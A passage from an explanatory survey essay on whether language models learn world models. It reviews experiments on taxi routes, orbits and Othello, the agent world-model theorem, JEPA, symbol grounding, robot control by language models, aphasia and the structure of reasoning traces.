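The second and third networks had the same size, design and training objective, yet one failed after a few detours and the other was hardly affected. The third had more data, but that is probably not the main reason, since the second had 14 times as much data as the first and did no better. Variety seems to matter more. A network that has seen only efficient trips has no examples of how to continue from an odd place. The same pattern appeared in Othello, where a network trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly and one trained on championship games failed immediately. Published text, which mostly records finished work, may have a similar gap, and reinforcement learning could help to fill it.

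These networks were small and built for the experiment, so they are weak evidence about general language models. Vafa and colleagues also tested GPT-4 and other chatbots on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues were complete. But when two different sets of clues leave the same arrangements possible, a model should accept the same further clues after either set, and GPT-4 scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the test did not require it to have learned a map from directions alone.

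### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a similar test in physics. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights on the positions of the planets. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in position, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well, because he had worked out that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

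F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Unlike Kepler's ellipses, this law applies to other problems too.

To test whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, the researchers trained it further on examples of the force. A network that already represented the law should need only a few examples. This network's predictions were poor, and software that searches for formulas found a different law in the predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. One of these laws made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and left out distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when applied to a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

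This failure isn't very surprising, because the simulated planets don't pull on each other. Every orbit is an ellipse, and a network that has learned to continue ellipses doesn't need to learn about forces to predict them. Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they went back to Othello. They trained networks to output the whole board, and the boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on them frequently matched those on the real boards. In both cases the networks seem to have learned only as much about the situation as their predictions required.

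In *From Kepler to Newton*, Stanford researchers Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blamed particular design choices for the missing law. The network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. These tokens start training with no relation to each other, so position 3,500 is no closer to position 3,501 than to position 12. Even after 20 billion tokens of training, the network's internal representation of space was so distorted that a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without a usable measure of distance, the network couldn't learn a law that depends on it. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up, and limited how far back the network could look.

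When it could look far back, the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. When it could see only the last few positions, it represented forces, as Newton did. For a short time step Δt, the next position follows from the last two,

r(next) ≈ 2 × r(now) − r(previous) + a × Δt²,

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes. With so little of the curve in view, working out a is the natural way to predict what comes next.

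The law was therefore missing because of an architectural limit. But the people who chose the changes already knew that the next position depends only on the recent past. A scientist studying an unfamiliar system might not know which restrictions to impose.

### What an agent must have learned to succeed

The taxi network did well until something unexpected happened. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that an agent can't keep succeeding at long tasks unless it has learned how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a limited number of states, all visible to the agent, and rules that don't change. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as "reach the workshop, then pick up the key", or a choice between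 such sequences. The agent satisfies a *regret bound* with failure rate δ if, for every such goal,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds).

The theorem states that the agent's choices are then enough to calculate an estimate P̂ of every such probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and δ is 10%, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the true value for an agent that can handle goals of 51 steps, and within about 0.05 for one that can handle 201 steps. An agent that can handle long enough goals must have accurate information about its environment, even if it fails often.

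The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a door sometimes opens when the agent pushes it. The agent can aim for the door to open either at most k times in 50 pushes or more than k times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches when k is around 15, the door must open about 30% of the time. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the world's rules accurately even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

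The theorem doesn't hold for an agent that only has to achieve a goal with its next action. Such an agent needs to know only that pushing works better than pulling, not how often either works.

Richens and colleagues stress that their proof concerns the information in the agent's *policy* (its rule for choosing actions), not how the agent uses that information. For example, an agent could choose its actions from a huge table that lists the best one for every state and goal. The door method could extract the environment's rules from the table, but the agent would only look up actions, without predicting or planning anything.

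If a language model with a harness reliably achieves long goals in an environment of this kind, it must have a world model in the theorem's sense, and nobody has to build one in as a separate part. But the theorem also supports the view that world models are essential, because it rules out general competence without learning how things work. The proof doesn't cover environments where part of the state is hidden, as it usually is in real life.

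### The notes and programs of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra writes down part of its model of a situation. In the ARC games, where nobody explains the rules, ARC Prize found that Astra's notes contained what it calls "compact symbolic world models". One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for moving two mechanisms, which Astra named after their colour numbers. Another lists the screen coordinates of the control for each operation. The note "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the player's position and direction, and that it isn't carrying anything.

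Astra went further when Fox and colleagues' harness let it run code. It wrote a separate set of tools for each game, including programs that read the board, modelled the rules and searched for a plan. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a route-finding program, then added one for combat and another for the patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is quite close to Craik's description, except that the small model is in a file.

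In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models for agents built on language models, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) count anything as a world model if it takes a state and a possible action and returns a description of the resulting state. They distinguish a language model that makes these predictions itself from one that writes code to make them. In the second case, the world model is the code together with the computer that runs it. Astra's patrol program is a good example. It is also clearly used, because a program can try out many moves on it before Astra makes one in the game.

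The notes are a less clear case. They record states and plans, but any prediction from them happens inside the network. A direct test would be to change a rule in the notes and see whether Astra's moves change to match, much as the Othello researchers changed the colour of a disc and checked the model's moves.

Here a system built around a language model worked out how an unfamiliar situation behaves and planned with the result. That ability is what matters for the debate, even if a program in a file doesn't count as a world model that Astra *has*. The much older chatbots that Alaswad and colleagues tested failed at a game even when given the rules, whereas Astra had to discover the rules by playing.

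Writing code has a practical advantage over predicting directly. The survey cites a study in which language models with extra training predicted the next state correctly about 99% of the time in structured text games. If errors at each step are independent, all 50 predictions in a 50-step plan would be right only about 61% of the time. A correct program doesn't accumulate errors, however long the plan is.

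The example's weakness is that the games are deterministic, so a short program can contain everything that matters about them, but nobody could write such a program for a kitchen.

### LeCun's alternative

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun argued that language models do well at tasks with predictable sequences, such as programming and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is far less predictable (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). His example was that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

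The technical claim behind this is that language models can't handle high-dimensional continuous data such as video. A language model can give every possible next token a probability because there are only perhaps 100,000 of them. A small colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible pictures has over 470,000 digits, so no model could list a probability for each. Most of the detail is also unpredictable and unimportant. Someone who sees a glass fall can predict that it will break, but not where each splinter will land, and usually doesn't need to.

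LeCun's alternative, which he set out in 2022, is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns what a camera sees into a list of numbers that summarises the scene, called a representation. A second network, the predictor, then predicts the representation of a missing or future part of the scene, and never has to fill in the picture itself. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied this to video. If y is a video clip and x is the same clip with parts hidden, training minimises

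‖ predictor(E(x)) − E′(y) ‖,

the difference between the predicted representation of the hidden parts and the actual one. E is the encoder, and E′ is a copy of it that changes more slowly. Without some precaution of this kind, the network could cheat by giving every scene the same representation, which would make prediction perfect and useless.

To plan, the system also needs to predict the effects of its actions. Assran and colleagues, then mostly at Meta, first trained an encoder with about a billion weights on over a million hours of internet video. They then trained a smaller predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, along with the robots' movements. Given a picture of the goal, the system predicts the results of different series of movements and chooses the series whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It performs the start of that series, then makes a new plan from a new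 camera image. In two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, robot arms controlled by the system picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere, without any reward or training for that task.

That is evidence that a system uses a world model outside a board game. Its planning is slow, however. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), V-JEPA 2 takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, although planning by generating whole pictures takes about four minutes. Someone also has to give the system pictures of intermediate goals. *VJEPA* (2026), a paper on a probabilistic version of JEPA, explains that LeCun's full proposal has several levels that predict over different lengths of time. Those levels might let a system set intermediate goals itself. Randall Balestriero, who has worked on JEPA with LeCun, told 蒋's source that the biggest unknown is how to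 tell whether the information a model keeps is useful for planning.

Progress since then has been modest. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes results in planning tasks as "promising yet still limited". *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (October 2026) presents a design that improved average performance, but planning remained slow, the system still needed a goal, and the researchers left real-world data for future work. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion to build world models. According to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), Michael Rabbat, a co-author of *V-JEPA 2* who now leads AMI's work on world models, told a conference in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and wasn't discussing products.

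Critics dispute both LeCun's account of what language models lack and the alternative he proposes. *From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that he confuses a language model's interface with its internal representation. The model's inputs and outputs are tokens, but its internal activity represents the state of the world, as the Othello experiments showed. The paper also argues that chains of thought already let language models plan further ahead, and that JEPA is at the far end of a spectrum that includes language models. This is a good answer to the claim that language models have no world model at all, but a weaker one for continuous data, because the Othello evidence comes from a board of 64 squares with three possible states each.

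The orbit experiments are more relevant there, and they support both sides. Cutting continuous positions into tokens damaged the network's picture of space, as LeCun would expect. But giving the same kind of network the positions as ordinary numbers fixed the problem, without a separate representation to predict in.

Danijar Hafner, who led Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, doubts that a model should discard as much detail as JEPA does. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft. It is trained to reproduce the images but makes its predictions in a more abstract form. By practising inside its own world model, it learned to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions.

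V-JEPA 2 has features of both camps. Its encoder and predictor are transformers, like language models, and Assran and colleagues connected the encoder to a language model that then answered questions about videos better than other models of its size. LeCun's approach therefore differs from a language model mostly in what the network learns to predict and from what data, and developers can change both without giving up the rest of the design.

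## Does reasoning need senses or a body?

A system that learns from video, as V-JEPA 2 does, has something to connect words to. Some philosophers and psychologists think a mind needs that connection. If they are right, a system trained only on text would be worse at thinking in general, not just at handling objects.

### Words explained by other words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unknown characters with more unknown characters, so the learner never reaches a meaning. Harnad argues that a system that only manipulates symbols has the same problem unless at least some of its symbols are *grounded*, which for him means that the system can pick out the things they refer to. Bender and Koller's example of an octopus that had never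 seen a coconut is a later version of this argument.

Harnad thought some words could get their meaning from other words that are already grounded in contact with the world. A child who can recognise horses and stripes and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes could identify a zebra on first sight. A fairly small set of grounded words might therefore support a large vocabulary.

In 1999 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed an embodied view of the mind, in which concepts are partly replays of perception and action. On this view, thinking about a lemon revives something of its colour and sourness. Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller reported in 2004 that reading "lick", "pick" or "kick" activates brain areas at or near those that move the tongue, fingers or feet. That activity might be only a result of understanding the word, not part of understanding it, but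 there is also evidence that damage to the motor cortex makes action words harder to process.

The weak form of the embodied claim is that some knowledge, such as what a lemon tastes like, requires senses. The strong form is that reasoning in general requires them, so a system without senses would reason badly even about contracts or proofs. Song and colleagues report an argument for the strong form, that people develop basic abilities such as working memory by pursuing goals in the physical and social world, while language models learn passively from text.

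Mathematics is a problem for the strong claim. DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 model that learned from text and from rewards for good proofs, without any images, reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. People with bodies wrote the text it learned from, and their experience may have shaped the mathematics. But if so, it is enough for the writers to have had bodies, and the claim sets no limit on a model that learns from their work.

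### How much do you experience a flower by smelling it?

The weak claim predicts where a model trained on text should go wrong. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using two sets of ratings that psychologists had collected from people. In one, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how pleasant they are and how easy they are to picture. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, including taste and sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body.

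The researchers gave about 4,400 of these words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, with nearly the same instructions. The models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much *human beings* experience each thing that way.

People don't agree perfectly with one another either, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model's ratings were as close to one person's as another person's were. They found no shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for the seven general qualities, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for movement.

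Unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text. GPT-4 improved over GPT-3.5 mostly on qualities linked to sight, such as how easy a thing is to picture and how much people experience it by touch. How strongly a quality was linked to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in these gains, and for 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

This is weaker evidence for the value of images than it seems, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its exposure to pictures. GPT-4 accounted for all six cases in which a model matched people on senses or movement, and Gemini for none. One of the six was taste, which photographs don't record and where GPT-3.5 had been far off. Xu and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3, which learned from text alone, performed about as well as GPT-4, so better learning from text may explain much of the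 difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The ratings also don't measure experience. A model that knows people enjoy flowers partly by smell would get the same score whether or not it could recognise a rose. Xu and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the poor results for movement. People may rarely write about which body parts they use, or this knowledge may depend on having moved. More detailed writing would fix only the first problem. The main models also date from 2023, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

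### What people born blind know about colour

People blind from birth have to learn what things look like without seeing them. In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 such adults to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. Their answers agreed substantially with those of sighted people on everything except colour.

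Kim and colleagues concluded from the pattern of disagreements that blind people mostly *infer* what animals look like from what kind of animal they are and where they live. They would infer, for example, that a bat has the texture of a mammal and the shape of a bird. If they learned about appearance by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have known colour best, because sighted people found it easier to put into words than shape or texture.

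Two years later, Kim, Bedny and other colleagues looked at colour more closely in *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults*. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought two bananas probably have the same colour, and so do two stop signs, because the colour has a purpose. They thought two cars might well differ in colour. They also made similar judgments about objects the researchers had invented.

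Conversation had evidently taught blind people more about how colour works than about which things are which colour. A language model should learn the colours of things easily, since its training text mentions yellow bananas far more often than anyone hears about them. Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied to the 2019 study that word patterns in ordinary text carry a good deal of information about how animals look, which even a simple program can extract. Kim and colleagues answered that such programs also have to infer appearance rather than look it up.

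So a learner can acquire organised knowledge about something it has no way of sensing, and the gaps are mostly in arbitrary facts. But blind people have stroked dogs, peeled bananas and heard horses walk past. Xu and colleagues point out that touch and sensations inside the body give blind people information that overlaps with what sight provides. In Harnad's terms, blind people already have the equivalent of "horse" and "stripes", and can build on them when someone describes a zebra. A text-only model has no grounded words to start from. Studies of blindness therefore show how little knowledge a person can miss by lacking one sense, but not what happens to a learner that has never had any senses.

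### Language models in charge of robots

General-purpose language models can now do a fair amount with a robot, even though physical skill is where the weak claim should be most secure. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A model practises each of ten tasks five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts.

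GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 scenes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, and every model succeeded every time at walking the robot to its goal. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes, so it succeeded in only 21 of the other 60 scenes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

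The models can also control real robots. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, succeeded 41.2% of the time. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

Some evidence suggests that a body may not be necessary for learning physical skill. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), Playground, which evaluates robot software, reports that language models rank first and second in its own index, ahead of every system designed only for robots. Across 21 language models, those that were better at writing code were mostly better at controlling robots (a rank correlation of 0.81), which makes sense because the models control robots by writing code. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly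 good at robotics*, describes an OpenAI employee who had GPT-6 Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, after the model's release had shown a jump in its ability to design objects in three dimensions.

But the newest models are far better with robots than their coding scores predict. Playground puts GPT-6.2 Astra 382 points above the trend, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of beating a rival by ten. Playground suspects that companies have begun training models specifically for robots, although its data can't confirm this. If so, only the older, much weaker results still show what a model can do without physical experience. Even the newest models finish only about one in ten of the hardest real-world tasks in Playground's data, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115.

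### What the failures have in common

Part of the problem is speed. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had models control a simulated four-legged robot by setting the forces in its joints. Real-time control would take about 83 commands a second, but a model could give one only every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while the model produced each command. Even then, models mostly failed at direct control, and none could get a humanoid to stand up from the floor. They did much better when they could tell a separate, already trained network to walk forwards or turn. These models were older than GPT-6 Astra.

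People divide the work in a similar way. Someone crossing a room decides where to go, and the spinal cord and cerebellum control most of the muscle activity. A fast controller is therefore a good candidate for a part that language models are missing. But adding one isn't a clean test of the missing-architecture explanation, because the controller learned from practice with a body and so also adds information that the language model never had.

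Google DeepMind's robots use two models, one that keeps track of the job and one that moves the body. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial of this design on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved a humanoid's arms and hands. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into the order the line needed, and it succeeded 96% of the time. Google did not say how many attempts the robot made or how long they took.

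Another reason laundry and dishes are hard is that cloth changes shape when a robot grips it, and a wet plate can slip. People seldom write this sort of thing down, but robot models that have physical experience struggle with it too. In the two-armed tests, specialised robot models are likewise good at simple grasping and much worse with soft objects and tools. Practice does help. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time and closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, compared with 0% on both tasks for the previous model.

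People can easily misjudge which senses a task needs. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist who had designed a set of difficult household tests said he had expected putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots from Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras. They had learned from hundreds of demonstrations in which a person steered the robot, so they needed experience of movement but not of touch.

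### Why do models still misread pictures?

Most of the errors on Google's test of easy questions were errors of perception, although the models had learned from enormous numbers of images. One possible cause is that the models have never moved around in the scenes those images show. A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein gives some reason to take this seriously. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for sessions in which one kitten walked around and pulled the other in a small carriage. Both saw much the same things, but only the one that walked learned to judge depth normally. The other kitten caught up after about two days of moving freely. But the experiment tested the use of sight to guide movement, which a model may not need to count coffee mugs.

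The other possible cause is how the model takes in an image. Usually an encoder cuts the picture into small squares and turns them into numbers that the language model can process. Many encoders are trained to match pictures with captions. Matching a picture to a caption such as "a dog on a sofa" doesn't require the encoder to record which way the dog is facing.

Shengbang Tong and colleagues tested this in *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024). They found pairs of visibly different photographs that a popular image encoder represented almost identically, then asked questions about the differences. People answered about 96% correctly, while GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading vision model at the time, answered about 39% correctly. Guessing would give 25%. The visual details needed to answer were probably lost before any reasoning began.

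In other cases the encoder's output contains the detail but the language model doesn't use it. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), Stephanie Fu and colleagues took the answers to visual questions, such as which of two points is nearer to the camera, directly from the encoder's output. These answers were far more accurate than those of the complete model, whose accuracy fell close to chance. The language model tended to give the answer it would have been most likely to give without the picture. More experience of the world would not help much with this kind of error unless it also taught the language model to use the encoder's output.

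Newer models get more out of images. Berman and colleagues replaced a robot's camera pictures with written descriptions by another model. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions than with the pictures, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. Most of the visual aids the researchers tried, such as colouring the image by distance, made little difference. One exception was a cursor that the model could place on the picture to find out which object was there and how far away it was. With it, the success of Anthropic's Mythos Preview with a robot arm rose from 6% to 32% on ten tasks. A compass that gave the robot's direction in degrees also helped every model tested with it.

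These aids gave the models no experience of having a body, which suggests that much of their trouble is in reading exact positions from an image. The evidence is not conclusive, because the cursor supplied distances that a photograph doesn't contain, and most attempts still failed even at 32% success. A cleaner test would train two copies of a network on the same images but let only one choose where to move, much as Held and Hein did with their kittens.

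A model can recognise an object correctly and still make a mistake that looks visual. When Opus 4.6 steered a real four-legged robot, it recognised a bin in front of the robot, decided that the bin was out of the way because it was left of a mark on the screen, and walked the robot into it.

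## Do models lack the control that directs human thought?

Opus 4.6 saw the bin and still steered the robot into it, so the mistake was in its reasoning. Neuroscience suggests one explanation for mistakes like this. Human reasoning doesn't depend on the brain's language areas, so a system that learned from language may have learned to produce it without learning to reason.

### Thinking without language

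People with severe *aphasia* have lost much of their ability to use language, usually after a stroke. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three people with aphasia who could no longer tell from a sentence like "the lion killed the man" who had killed whom. They could still subtract, even though the order of the numbers matters in subtraction just as the order of the nouns matters in that sentence.

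*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews many cases showing that some people with severe aphasia can plan, reason logically and work out what someone else believes.

Brain scans of healthy people point the same way. Researchers find a person's *language network* by looking for areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. These areas are largely inactive while the person does arithmetic, solves logic problems or reads computer code. A separate *multiple-demand network* responds to hard problems of many kinds. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, a study of 52 people, found that the multiple-demand network responded even to made-up words, as long as the reader had a task to do.

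The brain doesn't completely separate language from other thought. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* found that the language network responds when people judge whether a drawing shows a plausible event. But two people with very severe aphasia made these judgments almost as well as healthy people, so the task doesn't seem to require the network.

### Does a language model have language without thought?

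The writer Benjamin Riley drew that conclusion in The Verge in November 2025, arguing that people can still think after losing language but that nothing would remain of a language model without it.

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) gives a more careful version of the argument. It distinguishes *formal competence*, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from *functional competence*, which is using language to do things in the world and also takes reasoning and knowledge. "The keys is on the table" is a formal mistake. "The train left at nine and arrived two hours later, at ten" is grammatical but contains a functional mistake. Mahowald and colleagues found models surprisingly good at formal competence and unreliable at functional competence. They suggested that humanlike language use could require separate mechanisms for the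 two, as in the brain.

The brain evidence doesn't support Riley's stronger conclusion. It shows which areas an adult brain uses for arithmetic, not what a network has to learn to predict text. A network that reliably predicts what follows "356 × 911 =" has to multiply, even though people don't use their language network for that. Training may fail to teach multiplication, as happened with the small multiplication network, but we can't predict whether it will from how the brain divides its work.

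Aphasia also usually affects adults who learned to reason while they had language. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in an adult don't show that language and thought developed separately. Fedorenko and colleagues answer with evidence from deaf children whose parents didn't sign, some of whom had little or no language for years. These children could still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although some of their reasoning developed late. Fedorenko and colleagues attribute the harm partly to the loss of a major source of information about the world, which is a reason to expect a model trained on trillions of words to learn a great deal.

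The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) argues in *Language and Thought* that language models are a "possibility proof" that learning a language from large amounts of text can unlock significant cognitive abilities. He notes that only AI systems with extensive language training reason well across many subjects, and he attributes this to the way language compresses information. Thirty seconds of poor-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, nearly as much as *War and Peace*. A description that keeps only what matters makes it much easier to work out what follows.

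Rothschild leaves open how far language shapes human thought. The linguist Jeffrey Watumull goes further in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, replying to Fedorenko and colleagues that language creates thoughts and doesn't just express them. Rothschild and Fedorenko could both be right, because people wrote the training text after thinking with their whole brains. A model can learn from the results of that thinking, whichever brain areas produced them.

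### Looking for separate parts inside the models

Researchers have looked for a similar division inside language models. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues compared how 18 models responded to sentences and to made-up words, as neuroscientists do with people, and found units that responded mainly to language. Switching off these units damaged the models' language far more than switching off random ones, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026).

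The same method works less well for reasoning. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) tested it on 16 models. Switching off the units that responded least sometimes harmed performance more than switching off those that responded most. The units picked out by the mathematics test often mattered more for social reasoning than those picked out by the social test.

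Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) used a stricter method in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* They looked for *circuits*, small parts of a network, usually 5% of it or less, that are enough to do a task. For example, a model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". To test a suspected circuit, they run the model on the first phrase but replace all activity outside the circuit with activity from the second. If the model still answers "are", the circuit is enough.

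Researchers found circuits for ten tasks in five models. Circuits for formal tasks shared few connections with circuits for functional tasks, which matches the separation in the brain. But circuits for different formal tasks also shared few connections with each other, whereas the brain handles those tasks in one network. When the researchers tested whether one task's circuit could do another task, formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. The models therefore seem to separate formal and functional tasks only partly, and to have no single language network.

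We can't infer much about models' ability from this. Hanna and colleagues point out that if models had a clear division and still reasoned badly, the division would not be enough. Likewise, a model that reasons well without a division doesn't need one. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, still lists as an open question how separate language and reasoning need to be.

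### Control in people

As well as calculation, the multiple-demand network supports *executive control*, which includes choosing a strategy, keeping track of a goal and changing course when something isn't working. People can lose this while keeping most other abilities. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three people with damage to the frontal lobes who did well on intelligence tests. They could do simple errands individually, but when they had to organise a series of them in a shopping street, they broke the rules of the task and left things undone.

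A language model has no separate component for control. Soar has a fixed mechanism for handling choices that its rules don't settle, whereas a model uses the same network to choose the next step and to carry it out. Any control a model has must come from training or from the harness.

Some of this control seems to come from training. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning models' effort matches people's when inferring the best explanation of some evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) found that writing out long reasoning moves models towards the strategies people use.

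### 192,000 traces of reasoning

The largest comparison is *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026). They used research on human thinking to list 28 elements of reasoning, such as working backwards from a goal, breaking a problem into parts and assessing one's own knowledge. They then looked for these elements in about 192,000 written reasoning traces from 18 models.

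To compare people and models directly, researchers recruited 236 people online to think aloud while solving some of 30 problems, and collected 1,346 transcripts. Fifteen models solved the same problems. A language model, GPT-4.1, scored each element in each trace as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2). Because longer traces contain more of every element, the researchers multiplied each score by log(368) / log(number of words), where 368 is the median length. In a 1,000-word trace, a score of 2 becomes about 1.7.

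The models used every element that people used, and 25 of the 28 appeared more often in the models' traces than in people's. This may be partly because people leave practised steps unsaid. The main exceptions were awareness of the situation and awareness of one's own knowledge and abilities. In one problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts. A person and a model both concluded that the two friends have different communication styles, but the model analysed the case like an outside observer, while the person explained that they relied on quick replies for reassurance.

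An earlier abstract of *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, based on only 54 human transcripts, reported that people used more abstraction and conceptual thinking than models. In the larger sample, models used more of both.

The clearest difference came when the researchers moved from story problems, which have a definite answer, to case analyses, which have several reasonable answers. The table shows the change in each score.

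| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Checking individual steps | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Judging whether the reasoning is on track | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Setting and adjusting goals | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Assessing one's own knowledge | +0.12 | −0.16 |

When problems became vague, people kept monitoring their own reasoning, but models largely stopped. Li and colleagues think the models learned to check themselves through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so they check when an answer can be recomputed. That would make the lack of monitoring on vague problems a gap in training, and would also fit the models' trouble with research proposals, which can't be checked against known answers.

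Models also tended to start solving too early. In 45% of their traces on problems that require a diagnosis and a remedy, they began by reasoning forward from the facts. In successful traces, they were more likely to begin by picking out which facts mattered.

When people went wrong, their reasoning usually became less coherent, and they sometimes remarked that they weren't good at this kind of problem. Failed model traces were nearly as coherent as successful ones, so a reader would have trouble telling them apart, but the failed traces contained much less checking. This doesn't prove that less checking caused the failures, because models also check less on vague problems, which may be harder for them anyway.

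None of this made people better at the problems than the models. GPT-4.1 accepted 507 of the 1,343 human answers it could classify, or 38%, while the averages in the paper imply that it accepted about 79% of the models' answers. The comparison favours the models, since people were speaking without preparation and GPT-4.1 may rate polished writing more highly. Even so, the study shows only that people and models control their reasoning differently, not that this difference gives people an advantage.

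### Can a prompt supply the control?

Li and colleagues next tested whether models could do better if someone else chose the strategy. For each type of problem, they found the sequence of elements most associated with success in the models' own traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each sequence into instructions, which the researchers put in front of the problem. For a dilemma, the instructions are to isolate the conflicting values, then generate possible resolutions and follow each one through.

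They tried this on 15 open-weight models, with 50 problems of each type per model. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Models | All problem types | Ill-structured problems | Dilemmas only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest five | −3.6 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Strongest five | +5.3 | +9.7 | +18.8 |

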